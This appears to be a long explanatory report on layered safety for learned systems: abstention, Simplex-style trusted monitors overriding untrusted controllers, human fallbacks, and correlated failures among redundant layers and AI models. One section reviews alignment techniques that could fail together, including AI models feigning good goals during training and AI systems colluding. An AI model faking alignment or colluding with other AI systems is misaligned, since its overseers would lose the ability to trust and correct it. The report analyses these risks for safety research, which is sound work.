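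Even a false-alarm rate of a few per cent can produce frequent false alarms in a moving vehicle, because the vehicle checks its surroundings all the time. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a detector for an autonomous vessel that caught every hazard in a small test with artificially edited pictures and wrongly flagged about 4% of ordinary ones. It processes a picture every one or two seconds, so it would raise a false alarm every 25 to 50 seconds on average.

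### Letting the model decline

Abstention, or selective classification, is the reject option from the loan example. It assesses the model's answer, whereas novelty detection assesses the input. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines it with a confidence score g(x) and a threshold τ. The system returns the model's answer h(x) if g(x) ≥ τ and otherwise declines to answer. Coverage is the share of cases it answers.

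Suppose a model misreads 100 of 1,000 scans. A hospital sends the scans the model is least confident about to a radiologist.

| Scans sent to the radiologist | Model errors among them | Coverage | Error rate on the rest | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 50 | 25 | 95% | 7.9% | 5.3% |
| 200 | 70 | 80% | 3.8% | 0% |
| 400 | 90 | 60% | 1.7% | 0% |

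The last column shows the best possible accuracy on the answered cases, which the model would reach if it were always less confident when wrong than when right. If a is its accuracy on all cases and c is the coverage, this best accuracy is a/c when c is greater than a, and 100% otherwise.

Real models fall short of this limit partly because they rank cases in the wrong order. Developers often try to correct overconfidence by rescaling the scores so that predictions scored at 80% are right 80% of the time. Rabanser and Papernot show that rescaling does little to improve abstention. If every score falls but the order stays the same, the radiologist receives the same 200 scans.

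Abstention can be very effective on familiar data. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) presents a method that sets the threshold for abstaining based on an error rate the user chooses. On ImageNet, it could guarantee with 99.9% probability that the right answer would be among the model's top five guesses in 98% of the cases it answered. It answered almost 60% of cases, so a person or another system would have had to handle the rest.

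Distribution shift undermines abstention because models become confident in wrong answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that interpret satellite images on images with added disturbances, such as cloud and motion blur. When the disturbances were severe, withholding the least confident 10% of answers no longer improved accuracy on the rest. For the most overconfident models it reduced accuracy, because the answers they withheld were right more often than the ones they gave. A hospital that relies on abstention to cope with a new scanner could therefore lose that protection when it needs it.

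Better estimates of uncertainty also take time to compute. Mohseni and colleagues mention a method that had to run a steering network 128 times for each estimate of its uncertainty. That delay is acceptable in a hospital but may be too long in a car.

### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance avoids the problem of recognising novelty by checking for danger instead. A simple trusted monitor can override a complex untrusted controller. The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. It works as follows:

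1. The untrusted controller, now often a large learned model, proposes an action, such as continuing at the present speed.
2. The monitor, a program simple enough for engineers to verify, checks whether that action would bring the system close to an unsafe state.
3. A switching rule accepts the action if it passes the check and otherwise gives control to the backup.
4. The backup performs a simple manoeuvre, such as braking, that engineers have shown to be safe from any state in which the rule might call on it.

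The switch has to happen while the backup can still succeed. A car that travels at speed v, takes time t to react and brakes at a rate b needs a distance of

v × t + v² / (2b)

to stop. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 50 metres from 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and 105 metres from 30 (108 km/h). The switching rule must act before the obstacle is that close. It doesn't need to know whether the obstacle is a van or a piano.

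Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, that applies this idea to obstacle detection. Its monitor uses a laser scanner and a geometric method without machine learning. The method is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height y satisfies

y ≥ kx + c

where k and c depend on the scanner and its settings. Suppose k is 0.01 and c is 0.1 metres. The monitor is then certain to detect an object half a metre high only within 40 metres, and a car with the brakes described above must stay below about 64 km/h to stop in that distance. The guarantee comes with a speed limit, which a company may be reluctant to accept.

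Perception Simplex is also overcautious. It brakes to a halt even for obstacles in the next lane, because its monitor has no information about where the lanes are. Synergistic Simplex adds two-way communication between the monitor and the learned components. The monitor signals which constraint the learned planner has violated, and the planner can try again to propose a safe action before the backup takes over. The monitor can also use the learned model's estimate of lane positions to brake for an obstacle in the car's own lane but only release the throttle for one in the next lane.

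Safety engineers normally do not let a trusted monitor use untrusted information. Bansal and colleagues prove that an exception is acceptable if the function supplying the information neither feeds into the function being protected nor depends on it. Their proof assumes that the monitor never approves an unsafe action and that a safe action is always available. For cars, they also assume that the sensors work and the obstacles stand still, though the guarantee still holds if the obstacles are moving away. They treat lane detection as something that has to work anyway, like the brakes.

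They tested the design in a driving simulator by making the learned model behave as if a parked obstacle were not there. The table gives the results of ten runs for each system in each situation.

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
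| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

With both Simplex designs, the car stopped in front of an obstacle in its own lane and so did not complete the route. In a separate test with a planner that could respond to the monitor's constraints, the car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs.

This is good evidence that a monitor can prevent a crash that the learned model would have caused, without stopping the car every time. But the proof does not cover moving obstacles, such as a child running into the road. If lane and obstacle detection fail together, the risk is between that of the older design and that of the learned model alone. In the simulation, one network did both kinds of detection, so a joint failure is more plausible than the word "independent" suggests.

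A monitor that checks distances can also miss dangers it wasn't designed to measure. Dietterich describes a car that must stay at least two metres from pedestrians. It passes one at just over two metres, so the monitor detects no problem, although the car would have hit her if she hadn't jumped out of the way.

A more capable monitor could interpret the scene, but it would be hard to verify. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) examines using a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to watch for hazards once or twice a second and trigger a manoeuvre to a minimal risk condition. The safety analysis requires the model to catch at least 90% of hazards and at least 80% of its alarms to be genuine. On video, the better versions caught about 77% of hazards, and their overall scores imply that only about 38% of their alarms were genuine. A heavily compressed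 version, of the kind that might fit a car's limited hardware, missed 89% of hazards. The analysis rates missed hazards at the most serious level used for cars. It rates false activations two levels lower but still counts them as hazards, because an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre can also hurt people.

### Where stopping is safe

Some systems can make themselves safe by stopping. Engineers call a design fail-safe if it relies on this, and fail-operational if it must keep working after a failure. The same software can need either design, depending on where people use it.

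| | Car on a motorway | Aircraft in flight | Patient awaiting a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopping means | Standing in a lane or on the hard shoulder | Not possible before landing | Leaving the patient without a diagnosis or treatment |
| Main danger | A collision from behind | Loss of control or a collision | The illness gets worse |
| Time available | Seconds | Minutes at altitude, seconds near the ground | Minutes to weeks |
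| What the fallback must do | Steer and brake as far as a safe place | Fly, navigate and land | Get the case to a doctor in time |

Braking in the lane is the car's simplest fallback and the easiest to verify. Reaching the hard shoulder is safer for the passengers, but the car must find a gap in the traffic and check that the shoulder is empty, which it may not be able to do if its perception has failed. Stopping in a city can also go wrong. A power cut in San Francisco left driverless cars blocking junctions, and in a separate incident a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

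An aircraft's backup has to do a large part of the main system's job, so it can't be nearly as simple as a program that applies the brakes. The more the backup has to do, the more unforeseen inputs it will meet. Designers can limit its exposure by giving it a small task for a short time. Some fighter jets, for example, have a system that pulls them away from the ground and then returns control to the pilot. But a pilotless aircraft still needs a controller that can land it and that behaves acceptably in conditions its designers did not foresee.

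Diagnostic software that declines to give an opinion on a scan can still endanger the patient, because the scan must then wait for a radiologist. A two-day wait is usually harmless for a slow-growing tumour but can be fatal for bleeding in the brain. A hospital could make abstention safer by sending declined scans to the front of the queue, but if the model starts declining 40% of scans after a change of scanner, the prioritised scans will face long waits too.

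Many fallbacks can be partial. The National Academies recommend combining cautious actions with further sensing. For example, a car that can't identify something at night could turn up its headlights, and it should leave a very wide gap around a novel object that looks capable of moving. Such responses do little enough harm to be used on slight suspicion. Suppose slowing down does a hundredth as much harm as an emergency stop, counting delay and the risk of a collision from behind, and prevents half as many crashes. Slowing down is then justified at a fiftieth of the probability of danger that would justify the stop. This makes a detector with many false alarms much more useful than it would be if every alarm stopped the car.

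### People as the fallback

When a system can neither continue nor stop safely, designers often give control to a person. Mohseni and colleagues, for instance, describe monitors that warn the driver to take over when the software fails.

Handing over to a driver works better for limits the system can foresee than for surprises, because the driver needs time to take control. Suppose a driver who is reading needs eight seconds to look up, understand the situation and take the wheel. At 108 km/h the car covers 30 metres every second, so it will travel 240 metres before the driver is in control. That delay is acceptable when the software can predict well in advance that it will need help, for example because the motorway ends in two kilometres. It is too long for an unidentified object 100 metres ahead, which the car will reach in little more than three seconds.

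The vessel in *Foundation models on the bridge* has a more sensible arrangement. When its detector raises an alarm, the vessel carries out a fallback manoeuvre that keeps it safe until a person takes control. The person has time to think because the vessel does not need an instant response. A ship in open water can do this more easily than a lorry on a motorway, but a car that slows down before calling for help gains some of the same benefit.

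People also stop watching a system that hardly ever fails, which psychologists call complacency. In the running example, a car meets an unforeseen input once every 10,000 hours and mishandles one in ten of these inputs. Someone who drives for an hour a day would have to intervene about once in 270 years, and we can't expect anyone to stay alert for that long. Making the model ten times better would lengthen the interval to 2,700 years and give the driver even less reason to watch the road, so greater robustness can weaken human supervision.

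False alarms also make people less attentive, which is called alarm fatigue. If the same car checks for novelty once a second, it makes 36 million checks for every unforeseen input it meets. If one check in a million produced a false alarm, the driver would get 36 false alarms for each genuine one, and might reasonably come to ignore them all. The detectors described above have much higher false-alarm rates, of several per cent.

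*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* proposes acting only after several detections in a row. This filters out brief mistakes but delays the response. At one or two checks a second, waiting for three detections instead of one adds one to two seconds, during which a car at motorway speed travels another 30 to 60 metres. Waiting also doesn't help with a mistake that lasts, such as a shadow that looks like an obstacle in every frame.

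People are a much better fallback for decisions that can wait, provided the system chooses well which cases to send them. In the earlier example, the radiologist receives the 200 scans on which the model was least certain, and the model was wrong on 35% of them. If she had to check all 1,000, she would have five times as many scans to read, and the model would be wrong on only 10% of them. With the 200 scans, she sees errors often enough to stay attentive, but she never sees the cases on which the model was confident and wrong.

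## Whether the layers fail independently

Premise 4 holds that layers that fail for different reasons reduce risk together far more than any one of them does alone. Two layers A and B are independent if the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. In that case

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails)

Each additional independent layer multiplies the chance that every layer fails by its own failure rate, so five layers that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in 100,000 times.

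Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a power cut, disables every layer at once with probability c, and that the layers otherwise fail independently with probabilities a and b. Then

P(both fail) = c + (1 − c) × a × b ≈ c + ab

The table shows the effect of a shared cause that strikes 1% of the time.

| Number of layers, each failing 10% of the time | All fail, no shared cause | All fail, with the shared cause |
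|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.001% |

The second layer is still worth having, but the fourth and fifth add almost no protection. To get below 1%, the designer has to make the shared cause rarer or add a layer that cause does not affect.

Dependence matters just as much when nobody can name a single shared cause. In the two-layer example, the car causes harm once in a million hours because the fallback misses only a tenth of the inputs that the model mishandles. If it misses half of them, the rate is

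1/10,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1/200,000 per hour,

which is five times as high. The fleet of 1,000 cars would cause harm every 20 days instead of every 100.

Testing the two layers separately would not show whether they tend to fail on the same inputs. Suppose a developer tests both on the same 1,000 unfamiliar inputs, and each fails on 100. If the failures are independent, both layers will fail on about 10 of the inputs. If both fail on 50, each layer still has a failure rate of 10%, and the developer would find the problem only by comparing the two lists of failures.

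The overlap also determines how much a more robust model improves safety. Suppose better training cuts the model's failures from 100 to 50. The car is no safer if the fallback was already catching the 50 that disappeared, but it now handles all 1,000 inputs safely if those were the 50 the fallback missed. A developer should therefore work first on the model's failures that the fallback misses.

### Three sensors and a pedestrian

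Werling and colleagues describe a simple example that BMW's engineers use to explain why redundant parts reduce the need for test driving. A car has a camera, a laser scanner (lidar) and a radar, and brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of the three detect one. With this compromise, a sensor that misses a pedestrian can't prevent the car from braking on its own, and a sensor that detects a pedestrian who isn't there can't make it brake.

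The engineers record 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians, in which the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. A perfect record over 1,000 encounters does not prove that a sensor never fails, so they estimate the failure probabilities cautiously as p₁ = 1/1,002, p₂ = 2/1,002 and p₃ = 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

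p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 in 100,000

Testing the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, so testing the sensors separately appears to cut the data needed by a factor of 100.

Werling and colleagues assume independence only "in this first analysis", reasoning that the sensors work in different ways. But suppose one encounter in 10,000 takes place in fog so thick that neither the camera nor the lidar can detect the pedestrian. The radar alone can't make the car brake, so fog causes 10 failures per 100,000 encounters. That brings the total failure rate to about 11.1 per 100,000, ten times the prediction. Making every sensor ten times more reliable in clear air would only reduce it to about 10.

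The 1,000 recorded encounters would probably not reveal the danger, because there is a 90% chance that none took place in such fog. The engineers would again need about 100,000 encounters to show from data alone that shared failures are as rare as 1.1 in 100,000. Fewer would be enough only if the engineers had another reason to rule out shared causes, such as tests of all three sensors in a fog chamber. They could also let the car brake whenever any one sensor detects a pedestrian, which would work in the fog but cause more needless braking.

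BMW's full analysis includes dependence. Werling and colleagues point out that rain shortens the distance at which a car detects obstacles and also makes the road slippery, so late detection tends to coincide with a long stopping distance. An analysis that treated the two as independent would underestimate the risk of a collision. They also advise engineers to keep even a weak influence in the model if it acts on several redundant parts at once.

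### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

Software engineers once hoped to make failures independent by having separate teams write versions of the same program. In this method, called N-version programming, a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently.

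Knight and Leveson gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a simple anti-missile program, which had to examine radar reflections, check 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

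Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. Programmers at different universities made the same mistakes, so a common teacher can't explain them. Experience didn't prevent them either, since the most experienced real-time programmer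 made several of them.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, objected that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of these faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA project had used a process close to the one he recommended, and that its 20 programs did not fail independently either. They added that two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, so checking that no two teams made the same mistake isn't enough.

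Redundancy still helped in the experiment. According to the same reply, a single program failed about 700 times in a million on average, and a majority vote among three failed about 40 times, a seventeenfold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once in a million.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

People who never communicate can still make the same mistakes, and a short piece of mathematics explains how. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagine a large population of programmers who could each write the program. Let d(x) be the share of them whose program would fail on input x, which measures how hard that input is. If a developer picks two programs at random, then

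P(both fail) = average of d(x)² = (average of d(x))² + variance of d(x)

The average is over all inputs the system receives in use. If the layers failed independently, only the first term on the right would remain. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is rarely true.

Suppose that one input in 100 is hard and causes 10% of programs to fail, while the rest cause no failures. The average program then fails on one input in 1,000, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. They actually fail together on one in 10,000, because the same inputs are hard for both.

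Eckhardt and Lee also worked through a hypothetical case in which programs fail on average twice in 10,000 runs. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough for a majority vote to fail less than once in a billion runs. If some inputs were harder than others, to a degree that Eckhardt and Lee considered realistic, it would take seventeen. Adding programs can make the vote less reliable on the hardest inputs, such as one that 60% of programmers would get wrong.

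This is a problem for premise 4. The people who designed the detector and the fallback did not anticipate the unforeseen inputs either, so those inputs are likely to be hard for several layers at once. Overlap measured on ordinary inputs may therefore understate the overlap on the inputs that the layers are supposed to catch.

The same mathematics also suggests a remedy, which is to use layers that find different inputs hard. If a(x) and b(x) are the probabilities that two different layers fail on input x, the formula becomes

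P(both fail) = average of a(x) × average of b(x) + covariance of a(x) and b(x)

The covariance is positive if the layers tend to fail on the same inputs and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) credits Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller with showing that using deliberately different methods can in principle make joint failures less likely than they would be if the layers failed independently.

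Suppose half of a car's journeys take place at night. Its ordinary camera misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 18% at night. A heat-sensing camera misses 18% on warm days, when people are no hotter than the street, and 2% at night. Each misses 10% overall, so both would miss the same pedestrian 1% of the time if their failures were independent across all journeys. If their failures are instead independent within each period, both miss 0.36% of pedestrians by day (2% × 18%) and the same share at night (18% × 2%). Two ordinary cameras that fail independently within each period would both miss 1.64% overall.

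### Errors that AI models share

AI models often learn from much the same public data, which is another reason they might make the same mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems instead of students. It used the original specification, five coding systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests.

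In a million cases, two or more of these programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many had made the same geometric mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Programs written in different languages and by different companies' models often failed on exactly the same cases.

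Ron and colleagues then formed every possible trio of programs and had each trio decide by majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. They regard this as strong evidence that the method is useful, but one program's 10,469 failures accounted for more than half of the total, so much of the gain came from outvoting that program. Voting removes mistakes that only one program in a trio makes, but the worst trio still failed 419 times because voting can't correct a mistake that the majority makes.

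A broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller benefit. The researchers had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and kept the programs that passed three basic tests. On average, 88% of these programs were fully correct, and a majority vote among five raised this to 91%.

Five programs achieved, on average, 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have produced, but five from the same model achieved only 24%. Changing the programming language helped less than changing the model, and changing the wording of the request made little difference. No combination did better than the best single model, so a developer with a limited budget might reasonably start by looking for a better model.

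Their results for edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, matter most for robustness. On ordinary tests, 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain. On edge cases, the share was 72%, and the average measure of overlap was about two thirds higher. Edge cases in a programming exercise are closer to unforeseen inputs than ordinary tests are, though they are not themselves unforeseen. Eckhardt and Lee's theory would suggest this greater overlap.

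*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of many language models and found that more accurate models tended to share more errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. A developer who combines the two most accurate models may therefore get less protection than the models' individual scores suggest.

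Agreement between models can also create false confidence. In an exploratory test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) gave 46 difficult science questions to four GPT and Claude models, and all four answered six of them wrongly. When models from the two companies gave the same wrong answer, both usually had high confidence in it. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but the result shows why a hospital could not treat a second model's agreement as proof that the first is right.

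These studies concern text and code, and the overlap in failures between a car's vision model and its fallback may be larger or smaller. A fallback that measures distances by geometry shares no training data with the vision model, whereas a second neural network trained on the same photographs is much more like the programs in these experiments.

### AI safety techniques that would fail together

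The same question arises for the methods developers use to keep powerful AI systems from pursuing harmful goals. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten independent techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing, would have a one in 10 billion chance of all failing. If the techniques always failed together, that chance would be 10%.

They examined seven techniques. Three rely on feedback during training, which comes from people, from another AI system that follows written rules, or from a weaker supervisor who trains a stronger model. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty and alters them. Scientist AI is a proposal for a system that explains and answers questions but has no goals of its own. In iterated amplification,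 a person divides hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and a stronger system learns from the combined result.

Dung and Mai then asked which of seven conditions could make each technique fail. The table summarises their reasoning.

| Condition | Feedback methods | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept extra cost or weaker performance | – | Unclear | – | At risk | At risk |
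| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | At risk | At risk | – | At risk | – |
| Models learn early in training to feign good goals | At risk | – | At risk | – | At risk |
| AI systems collude | At risk, except human feedback | At risk | – | Unclear | At risk |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes bad behaviour in general | At risk | At risk | – | – | – |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | At risk | At risk | – | – | – |
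| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | At risk | At risk | At risk | – | At risk |

The three feedback methods require few resources and fit how models are trained today, but they share almost all their weaknesses, so using all three adds much less protection than three independent methods would. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. Only the last condition clearly threatens both, and it is a failure of robustness because it concerns behaviour in situations unlike those in training.

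Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory, and it rests more on argument than on experiments. It also doesn't estimate how likely each failure condition is. This matters because two techniques that share five unlikely failure conditions may be safer together than two that share a single likely one.

They conclude that a weaker layer can be worth more than a stronger one if it fails in different circumstances, and this applies to cars and hospitals too. Suppose a car's model mishandles 100 of 1,000 inputs and the developer can afford only one of two fallbacks. Fallback X fails on 50 inputs, including 40 that the model also mishandles. Fallback Y fails on 200, including 20 that the model also mishandles. Y fails four times as often as X by itself, but the car with Y has half as many dangerous failures, because the model and the fallback both fail on 20 inputs instead of 40.

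### Objections to layering itself

Layers that start out independent may not stay independent. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued in 1997 that a system with several defences can hide the decay of each one. If one defence stops working, the others still prevent an accident, so nobody notices or repairs it. The system then has less protection than its operators believe, until something defeats the remaining layers.

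This objection is particularly strong for a robust model. In the running example, the model needs its fallback once in 100,000 hours. If a software update has broken the fallback, a car that drives 400 hours a year would take 250 years on average to encounter the problem. If the model needed its fallback a tenth as often, it would take 2,500 years.

The remedy is to test each layer without waiting for the others to fail. Engineers can feed a simulated obstacle to the fallback every morning before the car sets off, and investigate every time the fallback had to act, even if nobody was hurt. Regular tests are easy for software that can run while the car is parked, but harder for a human fallback, because practice takes up working time and people behave differently when they know they are being tested.

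Redundancy can also change how people behave. In a 2004 article about guarding nuclear plants, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that extra guards may reduce security if each assumes that another will deal with a problem. He warned too that organisations may use added protection to justify greater risks. A radiologist who knows that a second model checks every scan may likewise read less carefully, and the model's developers may tolerate more errors because a radiologist also reads the scans.

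Clear responsibility reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. A hospital can require the radiologist to record an opinion before seeing the model's, and it can slip scans with known tumours into the queue to measure how many she misses. If her miss rate rises after the hospital starts using the model, it has to count the radiologist and the model as less than two full layers of protection.

Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment with Knight, later developed a more fundamental criticism. She argues that many accidents arise from interactions between parts that each work as designed, rather than from a chain of failed barriers. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999 even though its sensors and software each behaved as specified. Investigators concluded that the spacecraft's legs had probably jolted their sensors as they unfolded, and that the software had taken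 the signals for a landing and switched off the engines while the craft was still in the air.

Layers can interact in the same way. Suppose a car's model steers sharply around a mattress while its fallback brakes hard. Either action alone would avoid the mattress, but together they make the car skid. A calculation that multiplies the two failure probabilities would not include this accident, because neither layer has failed.

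Designers can prevent this conflict by letting only one layer control the car at a time, as in the Simplex architecture. More generally, Leveson's criticism means that engineers have to examine how the whole system can reach a dangerous state as well as how each barrier can fail. Engineers still have reason to use barriers. A monitor that keeps a car from hitting an obstacle works whether a fault or an interaction put the car on a collision course, as long as the monitor can detect the obstacle and the brakes respond.

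Layers can also share an assumption about how bad an accident could be. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, describes an electrical fault in 2008 at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The resulting flow of helium was much greater than the flow in the worst credible accident from an earlier risk analysis. If designers use the same worst case to size every protective measure, a worse accident can overwhelm them all, however different they are.

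Intelligent attackers pose a different problem because they do not choose inputs at random. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, argues that an adversary can probe every layer and target the weakest point of each. Suppose two layers each let through 10% of random inputs and together let through 1%. An attacker who can search indefinitely needs only one input that gets through both. OscarD concludes that one very secure layer may be better than many weak ones, and adds that extra layers make a system harder to analyse and give an attacker more to exploit.

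Ghanem adds that inputs designed to cause errors in one model often cause errors in similar ones, and that an attacker who corrupts a public dataset can affect every model trained on it. Several similar models may therefore provide little more protection against an attacker than one.

Layers can still help if they detect failed attempts. Suppose the attacker has to guess, each guess has a 1% chance of getting through, and each unsuccessful guess has a 10% chance of exposing him. His overall chance of success before anyone catches him is

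0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 9%

Without detection, the attacker would eventually succeed. But this calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who can buy a copy of the product and practise on it at home. In the comments on OscarD's essay, a reader with a background in safety engineering replied that engineers add a second barrier because even a good one can fail, and that the Swiss cheese model was never an excuse for weak barriers. OscarD agreed about the ideal but pointed out that money spent on a second layer can't be spent on the first. For a bank that faces determined fraudsters, the sensible order is to make one layer strong and then add others that work differently.

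### Seeking diversity and measuring dependence

Designers usually try to make layers fail differently by building them differently. In *Mitigating potential deviations*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov advise carmakers not to assume that failures are independent and to base their estimates on experimental data where possible. They suggest using sensors from different manufacturers, varying the training data, development tools and kinds of model, and keeping the people who test a model separate from those who build it.

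A shared part can undo such diversity, as happened in one of their experiments with a radio-controlled car. One model decided whether the car was on a straight or in a corner, then passed control to a second model that specialised in that kind of track. Early results were much better than with a single model, but the first model sometimes chose the wrong specialist, and the quality of the specialists did not help when it did.

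Layers with different names can also share weaknesses. Ghanem lists six things that two AI systems may have in common: training data, an ancestor model, training methods, surrounding software, the checking method, and the standard they check against. Buying the second system from another company changes only some of these, because companies often train on overlapping public data. A fixed rule or a mathematical proof differs more deeply from a learned model, but if the specification for a car's braking system omits people lying in the road, every layer that engineers build and test against it may have the same gap.

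People can add diversity because they tend to make different mistakes from vision models, as seen in the tests with distorted photographs. Ghanem warns that people lose some of this independence if they see the machine's answer first. A bank that wants a second opinion on an unusual loan application should therefore have an employee assess it before seeing the model's recommendation.

Developers can measure whether these efforts worked. Ghanem proposes a ratio that, for the running example, amounts to

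ρ = share of the model's failures that the fallback misses / share of comparable inputs that it misses in general

A ρ of 1 means the layers fail independently. A higher value means they share weaknesses, and a lower value means they compensate for each other. If the fallback misses 10% of unforeseen inputs overall but 50% of those the model mishandles, ρ is 5. Developers can calculate ρ only if they run both layers on the same inputs and record each failure.

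Collecting enough failures is difficult. In the running example, collecting 100 model failures would take 10 million hours of driving, or nearly three years for the fleet of 1,000 cars. Developers can get failures much faster from simulators or from disturbances they withheld from training, but the resulting ratio is measured on those inputs and may be too low for stranger ones.

Without better evidence, a cautious developer should test the whole design on a pessimistic assumption, such as that the fallback misses half of the model's failures. If the car would still be safe enough, its safety does not depend on the two layers failing independently. If it would be safe enough only with a fallback that misses a tenth of those failures, the developer needs evidence for that figure from inputs on which the model has already failed.

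## How automated vehicles are designed around the idea

A carmaker that wants robustness to count as a layer of protection has to decide which parts of the car should provide it, then convince an assessor that they do. Vehicle standards influence both steps.

### What the standards require

ISO 26262 is the main standard for faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. Engineers list the hazardous events that a fault could cause and grade each one by how often the situation arises, how easily the driver or other people could avert a crash, and how severe the injuries would be. Together the grades give a safety integrity level from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous design and testing.

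This standard hardly addresses robustness, because a car can misjudge a strange scene without any fault. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car hitting a pothole at speed. If the specification doesn't require the car to slow down on bad roads, this is not a malfunction and the analysis will not consider it. The standard also expects engineers to correct every error they find, which doesn't suit perception. If a car must detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate each to within a metre, intensive testing will always turn up cases where it fails, however much the engineers improve it.

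*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines how much of the standard's software advice applies to learned models. The 2011 edition listed 75 software techniques, 34 of them for individual units of software. About 40% of those 34 did not apply to learned models. For example, the standard advises against using one variable name for several purposes, but a neural network has no variable names. Other techniques need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which colleagues go through the code together. Some carry over unchanged, including testing with extreme input values and deliberately injecting faults.

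The 40% shows how closely the standard was tied to conventional code. A carmaker following the standard would lose much of its usual evidence, though the figure doesn't measure how dangerous learned models are. Salay and colleagues proposed stating each requirement by its purpose, so that any accepted way of making software easier to understand would do. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* later adapted the software requirements one by one.

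The proposal to use partial specifications shows how a sensible rule can weaken robustness. Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, but engineers can state that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall and have the software discard any taller detection. That would remove many false alarms, but it would also make the software ignore a performer on stilts at a street festival.

Robustness enters mainly through ISO 21448, which covers hazardous behaviour caused by performance limits rather than malfunctions. The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and developers must shrink the two hazardous areas. They look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, improve the car or restrict its use, and keep monitoring it after release. According to Mohseni and colleagues, safety standards treat a learned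 model as a black box and suggest improving its performance and robustness, which is an unsolved research problem.

It remains unclear how much robustness is enough. Werling and colleagues complain that ISO 21448 suggests dividing the acceptable risk for a whole car into performance targets for its components, but is vague about how. Experts at a 2024 seminar called the standard "notoriously ambiguous" on machine learning (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*).

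The gap matters less for driver assistance. A lane-keeping system could cause a crash by wrenching the wheel, but a simple limit on steering force prevents this without any perception. The driver can correct a gentler drift, so one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours may be acceptable, and engineers can demonstrate that rate on the road. At Level 3 on the industry's automation scale, the driver may look away until the car asks for help, so safety depends mostly on the car's perception.

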